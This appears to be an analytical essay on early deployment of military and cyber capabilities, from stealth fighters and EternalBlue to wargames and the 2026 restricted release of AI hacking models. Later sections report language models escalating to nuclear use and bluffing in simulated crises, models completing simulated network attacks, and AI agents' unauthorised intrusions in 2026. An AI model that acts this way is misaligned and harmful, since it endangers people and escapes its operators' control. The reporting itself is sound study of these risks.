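China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s with help that Germany had lacked before 1914. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the remains of an F-117, an American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior. The J-20's sides and rear were easier to detect, and its engines were too weak for efficient supersonic flight.

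They explain the contrast with Germany by two conditions. A country gains from copying only if it has the factories, laboratories and skilled people to use what it learns, and only if the knowledge is easy to pass on. Both conditions held in 1906. A steel company that made good armour plate could supply a battleship, and engineers could write down most of what they knew.

A stealth fighter meets neither condition. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and any of them may interfere with others. If three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch, radar may detect a plane that should be almost invisible to it. It takes engineers years of trial and error to learn to prevent such faults. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience but can't fully put into words. This knowledge is spread across thousands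 of specialists, so a spy or a defector can carry away only a fraction of it.

Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million remaking a material for its nuclear warheads, because the people who made it in the 1980s had kept few records and most had left. The country stopped building the F-22 in 2011, and when the air force looked into restarting production six years later, the estimated cost was $10 billion.

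Complexity may not be the whole explanation. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley replies that export controls and intellectual property law also hinder copying, and criticizes Gilli and Gilli for saying little about the arms trade. One of their own examples supports him. A spy ring told the Soviet Union how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union better tools. The shortage had lasted partly because governments restricted sales, and one company's breach was enough to relieve it.

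The judgement on the J-20 is also old. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, a 2019 follow-up in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli wrote that China lagged in engines and aerospace software. Chinese engineers have had seven years since then to work on both.

Stealth gave the United States the longest of the five leads, but no rival attacked to end it. Other states built better radars and missiles, and Serbian forces shot down an F-117 with a Soviet system designed in the 1950s. Stealth helped the United States in conventional wars but didn't remove anyone's nuclear deterrent, so even a long lead may have done its rivals too little harm to justify a war.

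### Reusing code and imitating an idea

The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel. It also spread to around 100,000 computers, mostly without doing harm, because its destructive code acted only on machinery arranged like the plant's.

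Criminals reused some of Stuxnet's code, and within weeks ordinary malware was exploiting one of the same Windows flaws. The part that attacked centrifuges was of little use to them because it worked only on plants nearly identical to the original target.

Other governments could also copy the idea of damaging an enemy's industry with software, even without the code. But they had to find software flaws to exploit and learn how a target worked, which takes much longer than reusing code. In 2012, hackers whom American officials linked to Iran erased the data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The attack was far cruder than Stuxnet and damaged no machinery. Iran may have been retaliating with the skills it had rather than copying anything. An essay on War on the Rocks argues that fears of copycat malware may be exaggerated and the effects temporary.

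That argument is harder to apply to EternalBlue, an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break in). The US National Security Agency (NSA) used it against Windows computers for more than five years. Former employees told the *Washington Post* that officials had debated whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft (the story appears in the Daily Herald as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*).

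A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained the agency's tools. According to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and the company released a patch in March 2017. When the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other exploits on 14 April, many users had not installed the patch. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools had infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before WannaCry appeared in May. WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread and held people's files to ransom.

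Six weeks after WannaCry, another program, NotPetya, spread with the help of the same leaked exploit, although a security researcher had told Fortune (2017) that WannaCry was probably the worst that would come from the leak. Each attack caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). The American government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so its rivals had used its own tool to do damage around the world.

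A capability may spread without a leak. Symantec's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* reports that Buckeye, a hacking group with links to China, was using versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec called this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools from attacks on itself and using them on others. But its researchers say they do not know how Buckeye got the tools, so recovery from an attack is an inference. If it is right, Buckeye was able to get the tools because the NSA had used them. Somebody was still using one of Buckeye's versions in September 2018, more than a year after the group had gone quiet.

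### How long a cyberweapon stays useful

The political scientist Max Smeets argues that cyberweapons are transitory, meaning that their ability to do harm is unusually short-lived for weapons. A tank can work for decades, but an exploit stops working against a computer as soon as the computer's owner repairs the flaw. How soon that happens depends on the type of flaw, how the attacker reaches the target, what the code does there, and the skills of both sides. Smeets thinks this favours great powers, which have the resources to keep replacing their weapons, and that it may help explain why states use hacking more for spying than for destruction.

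A cyberweapon can remain usable after it is discovered. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* lists the steps a victim must take to stop it: notice the attack, find the flaw, work out how the weapon operates, write a patch and install it. Until then, the attacker can use the weapon again, on the same target or on others. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had released a patch.

RAND researchers found that software exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted less than eighteen months and another quarter lasted a decade or more. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual, and that it tracked when flaws became public, not when another spy agency secretly found them.

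By Schneier's count, the NSA's stolen tools exploited five serious Windows flaws that Microsoft had not fixed at the presumed time of the theft, and nobody else had independently discovered four of them before the NSA told Microsoft (Schneier, July 2017, *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow*). Two years later, Symantec showed that outsiders had already been using some of the agency's methods without the public knowing.

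Strategists disagree about whether a weapon's short useful life makes states more cautious or more aggressive. Some argue that a weapon that works only once should be saved for when it matters most, and others that its owner must use it or lose it. A hypothetical example shows that both can be right. Suppose an attack today is worth 1 and uses up the software exploit it relies on. Next year there is a one-in-five chance of a crisis in which the attack would be worth 10, and otherwise it will still be worth 1. If the exploit is certain to survive the year, waiting is worth 2.8 on average.

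If a secret software flaw lasts 6.9 years on average and its risk of exposure is constant, it has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving one year. Waiting is then worth 2.4, and the owner should wait. But if defenders with their own AI tools cut that chance to 30 per cent, waiting is worth only 0.84, and the owner does better to attack now. Faster repair makes everyone's software safer in the long run, but in the meantime it can put pressure on anyone with a stock of secret flaws to use them sooner.

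### What might have happened if the leader had waited

We can't know what would have happened if Britain had held back the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, but another navy would probably have made Britain's older ships obsolete within a few years, and Britain would have lost its head start. Japan had begun building a battleship with a similar plan before Britain laid down *Dreadnought*, and the American Congress had already authorised two ships of the same kind.

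The case for waiting looks stronger for MIRVs. The Soviet Union was several years from its first test, and each side could observe the other's tests from a distance. An American pause might have left time to agree on a ban that both sides could verify. But the Soviet Union might have tested first during the pause, and the failure of the talks in 1970 suggests that a deal would have been difficult in any case.

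The evidence is best for EternalBlue, because patched and unpatched computers faced the same attacks, and the patched ones were safe from that method of entry. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable in 2017, but the agency would have given up whatever intelligence it collected through the flaw in the meantime. The value of that intelligence is secret, so outsiders can't say whether the agency made a mistake.

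All five cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember weapons that started races or caused disasters, but are less likely to have heard of one that a state fielded early without any rival responding, or one that a government quietly held back. The United States was the leader in four of the five cases, and in most of them the rivalry was older than the weapon. Gilli and Gilli had a good reason to choose Germany and China, which made a hard test for their theory, but two cases cannot show how often copying fails. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, warns that good historians embrace context and what cannot be generalised, while policymakers want direct lessons. The cases are more useful for explaining how a lead can produce escalation or lock-in than for estimating how likely either is.

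### Is an AI model more like a fighter or an exploit?

Training an advanced AI model has much in common with building a stealth fighter. The developer needs scarce equipment, large data centres and engineers who have learned from many failed attempts. A rival that reads a model's published description may not be able to make one as good. Export controls on chips add a barrier of the kind Farley describes. Gilli and Gilli expected AI to make weapons even harder to copy, but they were thinking of armed forces that have to build AI into aircraft and other complex systems.

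Copying a finished model is more like copying the EternalBlue exploit than copying a fighter jet. Fifty terabytes of stolen data did not give China an F-22, because it still had to make the engines and the skin. A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model on suitable hardware and it will work as well as the original, even if the thief doesn't know why the developer made each choice during training.

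The costs of an AI model fall between those of a conventional weapon and those of a cyberweapon. CIRSD's *The Invisible Costs of Cyber Weapons* notes that production usually costs more than research for a weapon like a tank, whereas research is almost the whole cost of a cyberweapon. Copying a model's weights also costs almost nothing, but running the model takes chips and electricity, and a hundred copies searching for flaws can do more than one. A criminal gang with stolen weights and a few servers would therefore get much less from them than a government with data centres.

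Smeets's argument applies directly to the exploits that a hacking model writes, but only indirectly to the model, because the model can look for new flaws. The model loses its value more gradually than the exploits do, as defenders fix the flaws it can find and rivals build models that find more.

A model may find a flaw in a common operating system from the code alone, but precise sabotage like Stuxnet would still require its user to know how a particular plant works and how to reach its machines. Stolen weights would therefore help most with attacks like WannaCry, which need no knowledge of the victim, and least with sabotage of this kind.

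A government may badly overestimate its lead if it considers only how hard the model was to train. If a rival would need eighteen months to train an equal model but steals the weights after four, the lead lasts four months. Like the NSA in 2017, the developer could then warn others and help them repair their software, but it could not get the stolen copy back.

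## What wargames and simulations show

Researchers can't rerun 1906 with Britain holding *Dreadnought* back, but they can test similar decisions in wargames, where people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis. They can put several groups through the same events and change one fact between them. For example, they could tell half the groups that a rival had deployed its hacking system and the other half that the rival was holding it back. If the two halves then behaved differently, that would be evidence about the effects of early deployment.

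Most games about AI rivalry so far have been exploratory. In their War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) distinguish games meant for teaching or exploring from games built like scientific experiments, which researchers play many times to test a hypothesis. They would like to see more of the experimental kind. According to another War on the Rocks essay, when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why they decide, so the discussion afterwards is essential. Such a game can reveal a fear or misunderstanding that planners had overlooked, but not how common it is.

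### Racing and striking first

RAND built a game called Breakwater to study preventive attacks on AI projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that either competitor might attack the other's AI industry to protect its own lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The designers want to know when a competitor would resort to cyberattacks or military force, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks it takes, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

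RAND describes the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater does not show how often states would attack. It may be more useful for testing the bargaining models, in which a state is more likely to attack if it expects its rival's lead to be long and damaging. If players struck when they expected AGI to bring lasting dominance but waited when they expected to catch up, the models would look more plausible. If they struck in both cases, something else, such as suspicion, would have to explain the attacks.

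The game is less informative about deployment because RAND's questions concern attempts to slow a rival's progress. A player who bombs a data centre to prevent AGI is reacting to a development project rather than to a system in use. AGI is also a far larger prize than a few months' lead in hacking, so players have more reason to take risks.

Beliefs about the benefits of reaching AGI first seemed to matter in another RAND exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants, led by someone playing the national security adviser, discussed their response to an acute crisis for American security that was also a sign of much greater changes from AI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged a more aggressive response.

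However, the participants seem to have already held these beliefs. People who favour tough policies may be more inclined to believe that a lead would be decisive, in which case the belief would not have caused their aggression. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups different intelligence reports about how long a lead would last.

Since 2019 a group of academics has been developing Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play governments and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. Facilitators who looked back on 43 games over four years also saw players reach international agreements, although these did not always hold.

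Forty-three is a large number for this kind of game, but the facilitators were describing patterns from memory, not the results of an experiment. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show whether governments would choose to race. It is also meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may lead them to expect a disaster.

Sometimes the moderator of a wargame, rather than a player, introduces the escalation. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. No player had decided to invade, so the higher risk was an assumption of the game, though the moderator may well have been right.

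Researchers could learn little about the probability of war from a few sessions, even if the game were perfect. Suppose ten groups play and none goes to war. If the true rate among such groups were 26 per cent, all ten would still avoid war about one time in twenty. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 per cent between two versions of a game, researchers would need about 80 groups for each version. They would then know how often players go to war in that game, which may be very different from how often governments do.

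### Giving one side a new capability

A wargame about hacking and nuclear weapons had 580 players in 115 teams. Each team led a nuclear state through a mild crisis and a more serious one with a comparable rival. The researchers varied only what each team knew about cyber weaknesses in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Some teams had a way into the rival's systems, and some learned that their own were vulnerable.

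Fear of being vulnerable gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that could get into the enemy's systems, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. This suggests that a hacking capability may be at least as dangerous for its effect on the government that has it as for how rivals react, which is the focus of much of the argument about early deployment.

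The experiment did not involve AI, and it compared having an exploit with not having one, so it can't show whether using a capability early makes a crisis worse. It did produce some evidence about lock-in. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to delegate authority over nuclear weapons in advance, or to automate the weapons' use, so that an attack on their communications could not prevent retaliation. Such rules can outlast the fear that led to them, although the game was too short to show whether the teams would have restored human control.

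In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this knowledge had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

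This is the best direct evidence that a rival's use of AI may matter less in a crisis than many strategists fear. But a small effect is hard to detect unless many groups play. The players were also reacting to AI in general, used throughout a rival's armed forces, and might have reacted differently to news that the rival could suddenly break into their power grid. And in early 2023, few people had seen AI do anything of military importance.

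More recent games have included AI hacking. In July 2026, CSIS hosted an exercise in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the attacks as AI-enabled. The exercise had the strength of using players who were unusually close to real decision-makers, but it couldn't show whether AI made a difference. That would have required another group of lawmakers to face the same damage from hackers without AI.

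### Autonomous weapons in human hands

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, describes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which both sides already relied heavily on AI and had many autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much freedom to give the machines, and they used these settings to signal resolve. By handing control to a machine, a player warned the enemy that an attack would bring a quick response, but also left less time to call that response off. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

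The game also suggested that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attacker who destroys a crewed ship kills people and can expect a stronger reply. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, found something similar in experimental wargames, where teams that lost a drone responded less forcefully than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. Using drones can thus weaken deterrence, because a state may be more willing to shoot at them, but it can also limit escalation, because their owner has less reason to go to war over the loss.

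All the players in Wong and colleagues' wargame had autonomous weapons, so the game can't show how the same crisis would have gone without those weapons. The inadvertent escalation shows that the danger is plausible, and the players' decisions show one way it could arise. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming more scenarios and evaluating whether new systems, and new ways of operating them, could cause escalation.

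*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), by another RAND team, did compare games with and without AI. Participants fought a small ground battle between American and Russian forces, first in a baseline version and then with remotely operated and fully autonomous systems. The rules gave these systems weaknesses such as vulnerability to jamming. As the players discussed what the systems could and could not do, they changed how they used them.

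The battle had already begun when the experiment started, so the experiment can't show whether AI would have made the battle more likely. The experiment is more relevant to the argument that people learn a system only by using it. The players learned something about weapons that did not yet exist, so a government could get part of the benefit of early use from a game, though it would learn nothing about faults that the designers had failed to include in the rules.

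### Can language models stand in for people?

Language models can play a wargame thousands of times, which could make them useful substitutes for experts, who are hard to recruit by the hundreds. To test this, researchers had 214 national security experts work in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams' decisions. The models' and experts' answers overlapped considerably at a high level, but the models differed on particular actions and were more aggressive under some conditions.

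Small changes in the instructions, such as asking for a discussion among the players instead of just the team's decision, affected how many actions the models chose and how aggressive they were. The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious. Descriptions of the players had little influence, and the results did not differ significantly even when the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

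This is a serious problem for anyone using models to predict what a particular government will do. Whether Chinese leaders see an American deployment as a threat depends on their experience and fears, and models that respond in much the same way whoever they are playing won't reflect this. Running the simulation more times would measure the model's behaviour more precisely, but it wouldn't make that behaviour any more like a human leader's.

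### Language models as heads of state

Some researchers study how language models themselves behave, because governments may ask the models for advice. Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* describes an early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera of the Georgia Institute of Technology and colleagues. In their 2024 simulations, the same language model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The model could send messages, make agreements, build up forces or attack, including with nuclear weapons. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

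Rivera and colleagues scored each action by severity. Posturing earned 4 points, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60, while de-escalation subtracted 2. All five models they tested escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. The models often built up their forces in something like an arms race but rarely launched nuclear attacks.

The total depends heavily on these weights. A country that postured 15 times would score as much as one that launched a nuclear attack, although most people would consider the attack far worse. The models are also several generations old. The study is still a useful warning that a model can escalate when nobody has attacked it, but its results are a poor guide to what current models would advise.

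Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one, so Payne could see when it was bluffing. He measured escalation on a ladder of actions, adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

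At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none surrendered or made a real concession, even when losing badly.

The result most relevant to early deployment is that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when a deadline approached and it was about to lose. A state is in a similar position when it must act before its advantage disappears or its rival's becomes permanent. If a state's lead in hacking were about to end, a model advising it might recommend using its hacking system while it still could.

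Another explanation is that a player who knows the game will end on a certain turn doesn't have to live with the consequences, whereas a real government does. The deadline may therefore have made the consequences of using nuclear weapons seem less important, as well as making action seem more urgent. A better test would continue the game past the deadline, so that a model that used nuclear weapons to win a border province would still have to govern a ruined country.

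League and Dawson also used AI players, in a game about two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. They argue that researchers need to calibrate both the players and the games before drawing conclusions about what causes escalation. When a model launches a nuclear weapon, the cause might be its training, the wording of its instructions, the scenario or the list of options. Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time and having people play the same versions.

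The choice of scenario can matter as much as the choice of model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. A model that behaves recklessly in a nuclear standoff might still recommend a sensible treaty a year earlier, and a test that begins with the standoff would not reveal that.

All these simulations are most relevant to what might happen if a government let a model advise it or act for it. Using a model this way is a form of deployment, and Payne's results are a reason to be careful with it. The simulations are much weaker evidence about how human leaders would respond to a rival's deployment. They also did not affect real networks, unlike the unauthorised intrusions that AI agents carried out in 2026.

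### Survey experiments on automation and cyberattacks

Survey experiments are cheaper than wargames because each person only reads a short story and answers a few questions. Researchers can test the effect of one detail by varying it between versions of the story and randomly assigning those versions to hundreds or thousands of people. Respondents have no opponent reacting to their choices and no time to change their minds, so the method is better at measuring first reactions than how a whole crisis unfolds.

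In *Out of the Loop Again*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked British members of parliament and ordinary citizens about a hypothetical crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. In some versions, Russia backed its nuclear threat with a system that could launch automatically. Such threats could seem more credible and make respondents more willing to back down, because automation makes it harder for the leader making the threat to retreat. This lock-in might end a crisis sooner while making an accidental nuclear war more likely.

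The result does not mean that automation makes crises safer overall. Survey respondents lose nothing by backing down, but a real government might respond by automating its own weapons. The experiment also covers only a threat during a crisis, not the years beforehand, when a rival could respond by building a similar system.

An experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider applies more directly to hacking capabilities. It found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a hypothetical cyberattack than against other kinds of attack that caused the same damage. This suggests that a government would risk less public demand for war by using a hacking system than by dropping bombs. But leaders may know more than the public about what an intrusion could lead to, and they may react to one that has not yet caused any damage.

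### How to isolate the effect of early deployment

None of these experiments compared early deployment with delay while holding everything else fixed. CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's AI, the nuclear game varied cyber weaknesses, and the surveys varied the kind of threat or attack. Four briefings about the same imaginary rival would be enough to separate the effect of deploying a system from the effect of knowing that it exists:

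| What the group learns about its rival | What the comparison with the previous row would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a new hacking system | (starting point) |
| It has a powerful hacking system and will keep it in the laboratory for a year | The effect of knowing that the system exists |
| It has given the same system to selected defenders | The effect of a restricted release |
| It has also used the system to attack a third country | The effect of using it as a weapon |

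Each group would then decide how much to spend on its own system, whether to tighten its defences and whether to sabotage or attack the rival. With about 80 five-person groups for each briefing, the experiment would need 1,600 players, nearly three times as many as the nuclear game. Researchers could save money by running a survey first and using the full game only for the comparisons that looked important.

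They could also vary how long the group expects catching up to take. If a restricted release provoked attacks when the expected lag was two years but not when it was three months, that would support the argument that fast-spreading software is less provocative. If the lag made no difference, the bargaining models would be leaving out something that matters to people under pressure.

Studying lock-in would require a longer game. The players in charge of the leading country would have to deploy the system early in some runs and late in others, spend several rounds building plans and budgets around it, and then learn that it had a dangerous fault. Researchers could compare how many early and late deployers withdrew it, and how much they gave up to do so. RAND's Tsunami game may be a starting point, since *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes national leaders integrating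 AGI into their societies as well as competing over it. But the players' own jobs and habits wouldn't depend on the imaginary system, so the results would probably understate how hard it is to give up a real one.

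## The restricted release of AI hacking systems in 2026

In the spring of 2026, governments and companies received real versions of two of those briefings. They learned from a leak on 26 March that Anthropic was testing a powerful hacking system. Twelve days later, they learned that the company was giving it to selected defenders. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had withheld the system, so the order of events is the main evidence about which reactions the release caused.

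On 29 March, before the release, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior American officials that Claude Mythos Preview made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The leaked draft described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking, but predicted that a wave of such models would follow. Anthropic's case for acting early depended on both claims. Early access would have helped defenders little if the model were only slightly ahead, and the company could have taken more time if its lead were going to last.

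### A head start for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April so that defenders could find and fix flaws before people who might misuse such a model had one. The outside launch partners were Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, Amazon Web Services, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the bank JPMorganChase. Many had already been using the model for several weeks.

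Partners could search their own code and open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and test their systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale but hoped to sell equally capable models widely once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests.

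In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. It also said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A foreign government could easily have seen Glasswing as a defensive programme, a display of national strength, or both.

Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it added organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access and let other security teams apply. Six months after the launch, Anthropic could still decide who used its strongest hacking models.

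### What Mythos Preview could do

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulation called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

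The simulated network was an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation involving industrial equipment, Cooling Tower, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems rather than the industrial ones. The results suggest a danger to small, weakly defended organisations whose networks an attacker has already entered, but they are poor evidence about attacks on an army or a well-run power company.

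Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and judged Mythos Preview's two main skills separately. Epoch, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch concluded that this was a major advance.

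The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools his project already used.

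The security specialist Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), where he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch's review partly supports his doubt about finding flaws, but gives strong reasons to think that the model was better at exploiting them. Epoch also found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws mattered. A Cisco executive quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) likewise valued the model's speed and its help in reducing false alarms, although Cisco was a launch partner.

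The model's lead was therefore clearest in the skill that attackers need most. Defenders benefit from it too, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from investigating a false alarm. But a rival government that saw the test results would have had more reason to worry about attacks than one that knew only Glasswing's defensive purpose.

### How long Mythos stood alone

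On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI had also put its model on general sale.

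AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Model | When AISI reported the result | Completed runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 |

Ten runs are too few to rank the models. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap of six to three or larger would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer Mythos had one clearer success: it finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had finished it. AISI notes that a later version of the same model can change the results without a new launch, which is another reason not to measure the lag by launch dates.

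Epoch thinks GPT-5.5 looked closer to Mythos Preview than it was because some early comparisons used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about seven, a gap of roughly four months' progress at the usual speed. The estimates are uncertain enough that the real gap could have been much smaller.

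For about three weeks, Mythos was the only model known to finish a simulated network attack, but it was probably the best at writing exploits for longer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy. This is another reason to expect short leads, since a company may catch up in hacking while trying to build a better coding assistant.

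OpenAI also used restricted releases. It sold GPT-5.5 to the general public but gave a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to approved partners. In September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it classed as "critical" for hacking under its own safety rules, but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June and released two further versions by the autumn. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newest version scored 76.3 per cent on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 per cent. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2 per cent, according to figures collected by Epoch. Each company's models face different tasks, so the exact gap between them is uncertain, but both were probably well beyond Mythos Preview, which had caused the alarm in April. The price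 had also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI matters for the risk of preventive attack between countries only if foreign laboratories are close behind too, which depends partly on how quickly developers of open-weight models catch up. But competition between the two companies did limit what Anthropic could achieve by restricting access, because it had no control over who could buy OpenAI's systems.

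### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A head start protects people only if they repair their software before it ends. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
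|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled, because Anthropic submitted more than six new reports for every new patch. By November the models had suggested 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94 per cent of those to be real, though this includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers did not intend to fix.

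Volunteers maintain many of these projects. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that several maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since late October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because so many were arriving. This saves its maintainers work but lets attackers see those flaws before anyone has repaired them.

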